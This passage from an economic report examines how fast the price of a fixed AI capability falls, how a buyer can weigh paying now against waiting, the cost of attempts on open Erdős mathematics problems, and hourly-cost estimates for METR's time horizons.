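A larger budget that adds five points could therefore appear to be worth two weeks or half a year. A benchmark has little room left to show progress when scores approach 100%, so the longer figure does not mean that AI progress slowed. Epoch AI's index reduces this problem by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, and time horizons avoid it as long as the test includes long enough tasks.

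### When the older model can't get there

Neither method gives a meaningful number of months when the older model cannot reach the level a buyer needs. ARC-AGI-3, in which models work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, comes close to such a case. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost of the full test at close to $20,000 at the maximum effort setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% eight weeks later for about $26,000. Sol had no higher effort setting, so the test gives no price at which it could have matched Astra.

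Some of Sol's low score came from the software around it, which by default dropped the oldest text when the context window filled up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping Sol's earlier reasoning and summarising old text instead of dropping it roughly tripled its score and used fewer output tokens. Similar changes raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost to about $19,000. Anyone who compares an old model in one set-up with a new model in another will mistake part of the software's effect for months of progress.

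Astra also cost less to run at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort. In ARC Prize's standard software, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort and 17.5% for about $38,000 at low effort. The cost probably fell because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it.

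## How fast does the price of a fixed capability fall?

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because they measure different prices. The first is the price per token, which sellers publish. The second is the price of completing a task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. Comparing it over time makes sense only at a fixed score. The third is the price of the best available result, which is the cost of running whichever model leads at the time. The price of a task at a fixed score matters most to a buyer who is thinking of waiting.

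The price of a fixed capability can fall while the price per token rises. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort matched o4-mini at high effort with about a ninth of the tokens. It cost about a third as much, so each token was nearly three times as expensive. The threefold fall in total cost took eight months, which is about fivefold a year (own arithmetic).

The price of the best available result has been rising. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that running the leading model on a benchmark cost 3 to 18 times more each year.

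### The price per token

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or nearly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which means they fell 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold per year, respectively (own arithmetic). These figures understate what buyers gained, because the models in each tier also improved.

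Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) holds capability fixed by taking a score that a well-known model once reached and tracking the lowest token price among all models that score at least as high. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond's science questions in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, the small model Phi 4 scored higher at $0.12. A line fitted through all the record-low prices in between gives a fall of about 40-fold a year, compared with about 27-fold from the two end points alone (own arithmetic).

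Across six benchmarks, the fitted price of reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The median across 21 combinations of benchmark and score was 46-fold a year. The next rate above the median is 73-fold, so leaving out any two combinations below the median would raise it to 73-fold (own arithmetic).

The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12. The rate of 900-fold a year is extrapolated from a line fitted to those seven months. The three fastest trends all cover this same period and all end with Phi 4 (own arithmetic).

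A large total price drop can also reflect a fairly slow annual rate. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats a figure from Stanford's AI Index that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The two prices behind that figure, $20 and $0.07 per million tokens, are also the end points of one of Epoch AI's 21 trends. That trend's fitted rate is about 16-fold a year, well below the median (own arithmetic).

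Price per token is misleading if newer models write many more tokens to reach the same score, as reasoning models often do. Epoch AI has since written that its estimate is not ideal evidence for this reason. It also wrote that the estimate is probably unusually likely to be distorted by models that saw the test questions in training.

### Adjusting every price for capability

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies a hedonic index to AI prices. Statisticians who measure inflation use the same method for computers, which improve from year to year while their prices barely change. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and used 4,605 benchmark scores to place models on a single scale of capability. A regression then separates the effect of capability on price from the effect of the month. The month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changed.

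Between January 2025 and July 2026, prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Adjusted for capability, prices fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The whole fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The capability-adjusted index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, although the margin of error allows for a moderate fall or rise.

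The estimate also depends on how Zhu handles errors in the capability scale and on which benchmarks link older models to newer ones. Under the alternatives, the price falls by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 per year (own arithmetic). All of these estimates use list prices, so they miss any growth in discounts.

### The price of a task at a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They took the lowest token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

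log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time,

where performance is a transformed version of the score and β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes when performance is held constant. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
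| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in prices. The rate also depends heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

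Roodman's estimate of 13-fold a year covers a longer period, from 2023 to 2026, and is based on the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fell by 39–43% a quarter on the games, or about 7- to 9-fold a year, and by 50–52% a quarter on the mathematics, or about 16- to 19-fold a year (annual figures are own arithmetic). Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the measurements begin in 2023, so charts that show the same trend over five years extend it backwards.

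The 13-fold rate is an average over the life of a capability. The cost of a newly reached score falls by about 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter after two years, or less than fivefold a year. Hindustan Times reports that this slowdown is pronounced on three of the five benchmarks. The table compares a steady fall with one that slows evenly over the first two years, using an invented price of $1,000 for a result when a model first achieves it (own arithmetic).

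| Time since a model first reached the score | Steady 13-fold fall | Slowing fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $77 | $26 |
| 2 years | $5.90 | $2.80 |
| 3 years | $0.46 | $0.59 |

The two columns differ most in the first year, which is when a buyer has most reason to ask whether to wait.

In individual cases, the price can fall much faster than either column shows. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question at the end of January 2025. That is the release date of o3-mini, a smaller relative of the model that OpenAI had previewed. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). The slowing fall in the table would give only about 140-fold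 over 18 months (own arithmetic), so this case is not typical.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task across the whole market, but withdrew the result in a November 2026 revision. The direction of the trend depends on the method and the months covered. One series rises by 36% a year from April 2025, another more than doubles each year from September 2025, and a third falls by 38% a year from March 2026 (own arithmetic). All three are compatible with no change. Zhu had token counts only from the summer of 2026, and had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens as it did then. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's record-low prices, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

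### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Token prices within a market tier | 2020–2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Token prices of all models, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest run of a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
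| Roodman | Cheapest answer at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token at a fixed score | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |

The difference between an average model and the cheapest one explains at most part of Zhu's low figure. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell only 1.6-fold a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3-fold a year.

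Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the number of tokens used. A buyer who needs only last year's score can run a new model at low effort, as in the FrontierMath example, and save money even if each token costs more. A price per token doesn't include that saving. The level of capability also matters, because prices fall more slowly for scores that models reached long ago. Many models had already reached the January 2025 median.

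Epoch AI's estimate of the price per token fell faster than its later estimate of the price per task because the token estimate covers the years when models began to reason at length but doesn't count the extra tokens this used.

The best-supported estimate is that the price falls 5- to 13-fold a year for work that resembles a benchmark of short questions. Epoch AI gives a similar rough figure of 5- to 10-fold. The price is likely to fall faster at first for results that only the newest models can produce, and more slowly for those that many models can already produce.

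### ARC-AGI-1 from 2024 to 2026

The original ARC-AGI puzzles have one of the longest public records of cost per task. Some early systems used software around a general model to generate and test many candidate solutions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) gives the cost of one such system, by Ryan Greenblatt, as around $400 per task. It also lists two systems by Jeremy Berman, which improved candidate solutions over several generations. The other figures in the table come from ARC Prize's published results.

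| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman's software with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 53.6% | $29 |
| o3 preview, six attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 88% | $3,000–4,600 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Berman's software with Grok 4 | 2025 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both o3 results about 14 months after the preview. The price of scoring at least 75.7%, the result of the cheaper o3 run, fell about 50-fold, or 30-fold a year. The price of scoring at least 88%, the result of the more expensive run, fell between 6,000-fold and 9,000-fold (own arithmetic). Both comparisons use the same puzzles and the same two models, so they differ only in the score held fixed.

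The larger fall is due more to o3's high price than to Gemini's low one. OpenAI used 172 times as much computing to gain the last 12 points, when extra computing was already adding fairly little to the score. New capabilities are often first reached by brute force like this, and their price drops sharply as soon as a later model reaches the same level in an ordinary attempt. Even the 50-fold figure understates the improvement, because Gemini scored 22 points higher than the cheaper o3 run.

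Better software can lower the price without a better model. With its reasoning mode turned off, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 15.5% of the puzzles when it answered immediately. Moghe and Chin then had several copies of the model describe the pattern in each puzzle, and another copy write a program to reproduce the pattern and test it on the examples supplied. This raised the score to 57.5% for 25 cents per task. Letting the program-writing copy trigger new descriptions when its tests failed raised the score to 67.25% for 62 cents per task. They used the public puzzles, which may have been in the model's training data, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

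### What makes the same result cheaper

The main technical reason the price falls is that smaller models can now do what only larger ones could do before. In an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain that the cost of running a model depends most on its number of active parameters, which are those it uses for each token. For each active parameter, the chips have to do more arithmetic and fetch more data from memory.

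Developers have several ways to reduce that number. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Among models that anyone can download, Gundlach and colleagues found that this design offered the best value at moderate and high cost, while undivided models remained cheaper at the lowest scores. They caution that mixture-of-experts models also tend to be newer, so the design may not explain the whole advantage.

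Companies have also found cheaper ways to run a model of a given size. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Reading the parameters from memory takes just under a millisecond for each token the model writes, whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds. Serving more users at once therefore lowers the cost per user, up to about 870 users for requests of moderate length. In speculative decoding, another technique, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this increases a system's total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

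Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning considerably shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at reasoning within a single token, so some problems that once needed a long chain of thought may now need only a short one.

Cheaper chips account for less of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing drops by 30% a year. To separate out the effect of competition, they look at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell. Sellers can't charge much more for these models than they cost to run, so prices should follow that cost. If prices fall faster across all models than across open-weight ones, shrinking profit margins may explain the difference. Multiplying the three factors in the table gives the total (own arithmetic from their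 estimates).

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

"Algorithms" here means everything that chips and competition do not explain, including better training data and distillation. The roughly threefold estimate is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond. The earlier LessWrong analysis, which used other benchmarks and methods, estimated a 3- to 12-fold fall per year for open-weight models. It also found that the price of input tokens fell almost twice as fast as that of output tokens. Because reasoning consists of output tokens, the fall in blended prices overstates the benefit to buyers with large reasoning budgets.

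### What could slow the fall

Competition lowers prices by cutting profit margins, so Gundlach and colleagues expect its effect to stop once prices are close to costs. Technical improvements could continue to lower prices for longer. They saw signs of a slowdown in mid-2025, when price trends for all models were moving closer to the slower trend for open-weight models. Competition was still putting pressure on prices in 2026, when PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen token prices within six weeks.

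Models may also reach a minimum useful size. Epoch AI suspects that below some number of parameters a model can't be a capable general agent, however its developer trains it.

Scarce computing capacity could raise the price of a token even as models need fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the available evidence suggests that demand grows about tenfold. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones. Estimated demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At the top of that range, demand would catch up with supply in about a year and a half if all requests were short. If all were very long, it would already have been eight times supply (own arithmetic). Agents make long requests, so their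 users would feel a shortage first. These figures are very uncertain, partly because Epoch AI does not know the average size of the models behind today's demand.

Buyers may not have benefited from all of the measured fall, because benchmarks overstate how capable small models are. Epoch AI observes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. If a cheap model matches an expensive one on a benchmark but not at work, the price of getting the work done has fallen less than the price of reaching that benchmark score.

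In Zhu's audit, six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing these six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it shrank the premium that buyers appeared to pay for extra capability. The fastest-falling version of the index then fell 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold (own arithmetic). The check can't prove contamination, since models from different years also differ in other ways.

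The rate is least certain for long agentic work, where a single task can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Roodman's benchmarks consist of questions and games, and Gundlach and colleagues had too few software results to rule out rising prices. On MirrorCode, one company's newer model cost a third as much as its predecessor, while another company's cost three times as much. A buyer who expects the price of a long agentic task to fall tenfold in a year is relying on evidence from much shorter tasks.

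## When is it better to pay now than to wait?

If the price of a result falls at a steady rate, a buyer can calculate when it will become affordable. Suppose the result costs P today, the price falls by a factor of g a year, and the buyer can spend at most B. The wait in years is

T = ln(P/B) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take the imagined job from Epoch AI, copying a complex economic model's web interface for $50,000. A buyer with $500 has to wait 2 years if the price falls tenfold a year, 2.9 years if it falls fivefold and 4.2 years if it falls threefold. Doubling the budget to $1,000 shortens the wait by less than four months at the tenfold rate and by almost eight at the threefold rate (own arithmetic).

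This formula gives the date when the buyer can afford the job, which may not be the best date to buy it. A buyer who already has $50,000 might save most of it by waiting, while a buyer with $500 might lose far more than that by going two years without the result.

### Weighing the price against the delay

Let v be the value the buyer loses for each year of delay. Buying after t years then costs, in total,

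P × g^(−t) + v × t.

The first term is the price at that time, and the second is the cost of having waited. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the price falls by more than the delay costs. The price falls at a rate of P × ln(g) × g^(−t) a year, and setting this equal to v gives

best wait = ln(P × ln(g)/v) / ln(g).

If v is greater than P × ln(g), the best wait is zero. This rule is the report's own illustration. With P = $50,000, g = 10 and v = $20,000, the best wait is about nine months (own arithmetic):

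| Wait | Price | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 6 months | $15,800 | $10,000 | $25,800 |
| 9 months | $8,700 | $15,200 | $23,900 |
| 1 year | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 years | $500 | $40,000 | $40,500 |

Any wait between six months and a year costs nearly the same, so the exact date matters little. Waiting two years for the price to reach $500 costs almost as much as buying immediately.

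The best time to buy is when the price equals v/ln(g), where v is the cost of a year's delay and g is the factor by which prices fall each year. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting price. It equals the cost of about five months' delay if prices fall tenfold a year, or seven and a half months' delay if they fall fivefold. A buyer can therefore compare today's quote with the cost of going a few months without the result.

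The value v covers only what the buyer gains by having the result sooner. A result worth a million dollars has a v close to zero if it will be just as useful next year, so the buyer should wait.

In December 1999, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out the same mathematics for buying computers. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* minimises the total time spent waiting for a faster computer and running a calculation on it, assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, any calculation that would take less than 26 months should start at once. One that would take 41 months finishes about three months earlier if its owner waits a year and then buys a newer computer. The 26 months corresponds to 1/ln(g) in the rule above, which is about five months when prices fall tenfold a year. *Simulations*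 (2012) repeats the calculation and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation, which will fail at some point. The rate g is also an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

### When the price falls faster or slower than expected

Estimates of g range from less than twofold to 13-fold a year even without the most extreme ones. In the example, this uncertainty changes the total cost a great deal but has less effect on the best time to buy (own arithmetic):

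| Yearly price fall | Best wait | Price at that time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 6 months | $37,700 | $48,300 |
| 3-fold | 11 months | $18,200 | $36,600 |
| 5-fold | 10 months | $12,400 | $29,700 |
| 10-fold | 9 months | $8,700 | $23,900 |
| 13-fold | 9 months | $7,800 | $22,300 |

Waiting saves little when prices fall slowly, and the buyer in the example should not wait at all if they fall by less than about 1.5-fold a year. When prices fall fast, most of the saving comes early.

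A wrong guess about g can therefore cost little. Suppose the buyer expects a tenfold fall and buys after nine months, but the price falls at only a threefold rate. The total cost is about $300 higher than with the best timing. Waiting for the price to reach the expected $8,700 would be worse, because it would take 19 months and cost about $4,000 more than the best timing (own arithmetic). If g is uncertain, setting a purchase date is safer than setting a target price.

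Zhu found that real prices also fall in steps, mainly when new models come out. The time to reconsider a purchase is therefore just after a release. Between releases, a buyer who waits usually loses time without getting anything in return.

Epoch AI expects demand for tokens to outgrow supply. Limited capacity could therefore slow the fall in prices, or even reverse it for the newest models. A buyer who waits for a lower price might then have to pay more or not get access at all.

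The rule also depends on the buyer wanting the same result over time. Someone who always wants the best result available may face a rising price. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, computing becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much of it, so the cost of the best score rises tenfold.

### Failed attempts, wages and deadlines

Failed attempts also cost money, so if each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the buyer can reliably recognise success, the P in the rule should be the expected price of a success, c/p. A new model can change both numbers. If the cost of an attempt falls to a third and its chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, the expected price falls ninefold (own arithmetic). If today's model has no realistic chance of success, as on tasks that have not been solved at any tested budget, paying more is pointless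 and the buyer has to wait or find another way to do the work.

The alternative is often to hire a person. In the $50,000 example, the best-timed AI purchase costs $23,900 including the delay, so a person who could deliver immediately for less would be the better choice. If the person needs three months, the delay costs $5,000, so the fee has to be below $18,900 (own arithmetic).

Redwood Research recommends measuring the cost of AI as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. It expects this fraction to stay roughly constant as tasks get longer, up to a point that depends on the model, and then to climb. In its example for work that is easy to check, it supposes that a model needs eight times as much computing to complete tasks twice as long. Each doubling in length would then make AI four times as expensive relative to a person. A model that costs 5% as much as a person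 when the climb begins would cost 80% as much after two doublings and more than three times as much after three (own arithmetic). The eightfold figure is a guess, but it shows how quickly a person could become cheaper than AI as tasks get longer.

A deadline changes the calculation because delay no longer has a steady cost. If the copied interface is needed in six months and has no value before or after, the buyer should wait almost until then and pay about $15,800. Buying a month earlier, to leave time for a second attempt, adds about $3,300 (own arithmetic).

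When only the first to find something is paid, the cost of waiting depends on how likely a rival is to find it first. If the reward is $100,000 and a rival has a 20% chance of finding it each year, waiting a year costs about $20,000 on average.

### One-off results and repeated work

A buyer pays for a proof, a new algorithm or a security flaw once and can then use it any number of times. Each use raises v but not P. Suppose a $50,000 search would find an algorithm that saves one dollar per run, and prices fall tenfold each year. A company that runs the algorithm 10,000 times a year should wait about a year before paying for the search. A company that runs it 500,000 times a year loses $500,000 for each year of delay, over four times the threshold, and should pay at once (own arithmetic).

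The economist Tom Cunningham's *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) distinguishes models that share existing knowledge from those that create new knowledge. One query for existing knowledge can tell a user what an expert would think, and further queries on the same question soon add little. But he argues that using billions of tokens to create new knowledge about one problem can be worthwhile if the solution applies widely. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found a more efficient way to schedule work in the company's data centres, which can benefit every later job. Willison's blog post *1st August 2026* (2026) mentions another large one-off expense, the $100,000 that Anthropic spent on tokens to search for weaknesses in cryptography.

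Cunningham suspects that many everyday problems are versions of a few general ones. He therefore expects AI companies to spend heavily on solving the general problems once and very little on each customer's version.

A company that runs a routine service pays for a larger budget each time the service is used. Suppose it answers a million questions a year, and the larger budget adds five cents to the cost of each answer but only two cents to its value. The extra cost is $50,000 a year and the extra value is $20,000, as in the main example, but the decision is simpler. The company should start paying when the extra cost falls to two cents per answer, which takes about five months if costs fall tenfold a year. It has no reason to wait longer, because starting then doesn't prevent it from paying next year's lower price for next year's answers (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

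That changes if the company must first spend a lot to install the system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses this case in a purely theoretical two-period model. A company can install AI now, wait and decide next year, or run a small pilot to learn how to use AI better. An installed system benefits only partly from progress in later models, because it is built around today's models.

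Suppose a company can install an AI system for $60,000. Today's AI would earn it $40,000 a year, and next year's is expected to earn $80,000, but a system installed today would capture only a fifth of that improvement.

- Installing now earns $40,000 this year and $48,000 next year, a profit of $28,000.
- Waiting earns $80,000 − $60,000 = $20,000, so installing now is better.
- If next year's AI is equally likely to earn $40,000 or $120,000, the company that waits can install it only in the good case. Waiting is then worth half of $60,000, or $30,000, and beats installing now.
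- If a $5,000 pilot makes later use a quarter more valuable, the good case earns $150,000. The pilot is worth half of $90,000 minus its cost, or $40,000, and is the best choice.

Average progress is the same throughout, so uncertainty alone makes waiting more attractive here. If the company could swap in new models freely, installing now would earn $60,000, more than any alternative. Tewari also shows that faster expected progress can be a reason to postpone installation when the installed system would benefit little from it.

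Another reason to wait for a one-off result is that somebody else may pay for it and publish the solution, which everyone else can then get for almost nothing. Cunningham points out that the profit from new knowledge depends on being ahead of the next-best competitor. He therefore expects developers to use their discoveries themselves or license them to partners instead of selling the ability to make discoveries.

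### Sixty-eight open mathematics problems

Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models made one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. A solution counted only if the proof checker Lean accepted it. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

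Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, since 3% of the $300 attempts succeeded. But failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the software counted tokens at Sol's prices, which were about half as high. The official score excludes a third problem that Astra solved with the extra money, for $405. The whole run cost about $37,000, or about $12,000 for each of the three solutions (own arithmetic).

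Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

All attempts cost over $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600, about 2% of the total. Someone who knew which problems Astra could solve, and succeeded on the first attempt at each, could have solved all five for about $1,600 (own arithmetic).

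The cost of successful attempts alone is therefore a poor guide to what a buyer should expect to pay. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a rough token cost for solving ten other long-open problems, but Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

Astra may still be able to solve the other 56 problems it failed, because no problem had more than five attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts will all fail 30% of the time (own arithmetic). Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more leads to more solutions, but the extra attempts were too unsystematic to show how many more.

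They also suggest that $10,000 is a modest price for solving an important open problem. By the rule above, assuming prices fall tenfold a year, paying that now is better than waiting only if having the solution a year earlier is worth more than $23,000. At $44,000 per solution, having it a year earlier would have to be worth more than $101,000 (own arithmetic).

A short wait helped in this case. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Many came from manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took about three hours of computing at the level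 of ChatGPT Pro. If every problem took that long and each family answers one problem, the model used about 32 hours of computing per family, including failures (own arithmetic).

Some of those results may turn out to be wrong. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had proofs that a computer could check. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI had not released the model, so people outside the company could not have paid to get these solutions sooner and had to wait until October, when they could read them for free.

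## How much of the measured progress comes from higher spending?

Graphs of AI progress usually leave out what each result cost. If every new record takes a larger budget than the last, the rising line partly reflects rising spending. The trend could then continue long after the results become too expensive for anyone to use.

METR's time horizons are the best-known trend of this kind. In the seven years to late 2025, the length of software task that the leading models could complete half the time grew from a few seconds to a few hours. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord points out that over the same period models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they write per task grew about 100,000-fold. Developers also found large savings, so cost did not rise as fast as model size and token use, but Ord thought it plausible that cost had also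 risen exponentially.

A higher cost per task is not a problem in itself, because longer tasks cost more when people do them too. It helps to split the cost into two factors:

cost of a task = hours a person would need × AI cost per human hour.

If tasks get three times longer each year and cost three times as much, AI stays equally competitive with people. If the cost per task grows 40-fold while tasks get only four times longer, the cost per hour of equivalent human work has grown tenfold (own arithmetic). AI's competitiveness therefore depends on whether this hourly cost is rising.

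### Ord's estimate of hourly cost

Ord calls the second factor the "hourly" cost, which he defines as the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent spends $20 on a job that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes.

He asked METR for its cost data, but he could not answer the question from its total spending. METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and often well past that point, because overspending does no harm when the aim is to find the model's maximum performance. The totals therefore range from just enough to reach that maximum to many times more than necessary.

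Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It shows how the time horizons of several models grow with the spending limit, with both axes logarithmic. He added diagonal lines of constant hourly cost, along which ten times the money buys tasks ten times as long. The cheapest diagonal that touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. Spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1% before the sweet spot and by less than 1% after it.

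METR's headline figures lie further along the curve, near the plateau. Ord marks the start of the plateau with a saturation point, where the budget has to grow by 10% to lengthen the horizon by 1%. He acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost elsewhere on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same at any length |
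| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 on 45-minute tasks, $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon |

For GPT-5, these figures imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour horizon, so spending 24 times as much made the horizon less than three times as long (own arithmetic). At its full horizon, o3 cost nearly three times as much as an engineer and failed half the time.

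Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable growth in run-time compute drives part of METR's trend. If so, practical uses of AI agents will fall further behind the trend.

Ord acknowledged several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and he did not calculate trend lines or plot hourly cost against release date. The date matters because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 have the same lowest cost even though they came out in different years. Some models also did not give their answers until the last moment, which distorts the ends of their curves.

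A bigger problem is that METR appears to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If o3 cost a third as much, its $350 an hour would fall to about $117, just below the engineer's rate (own arithmetic).

Ord's method also makes AI look more expensive than it is. METR estimates a time horizon from a model's results on tasks of every length. A higher spending limit adds successes, many of them on tasks longer than the horizon, and these raise the estimate. The limit therefore has to cover the cost of, say, a four-hour task, but Ord divides it by a horizon of about two hours. In a later analysis of METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's successes on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29. Reaching a horizon in that range by Ord's method takes a limit of more than $10.

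### Longer tasks or higher spending

In the Redwood Research essay that recommends measuring AI's cost as a fraction of human cost, Ryan Greenblatt separates two reasons for rising bills. Models may be doing larger tasks, or they may be using more computing relative to what a person would cost for the same task. He counts only the latter as progress bought with run-time compute. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and compare two possible successors to the same model (invented figures):

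| Model | Longest task | AI cost | Human cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
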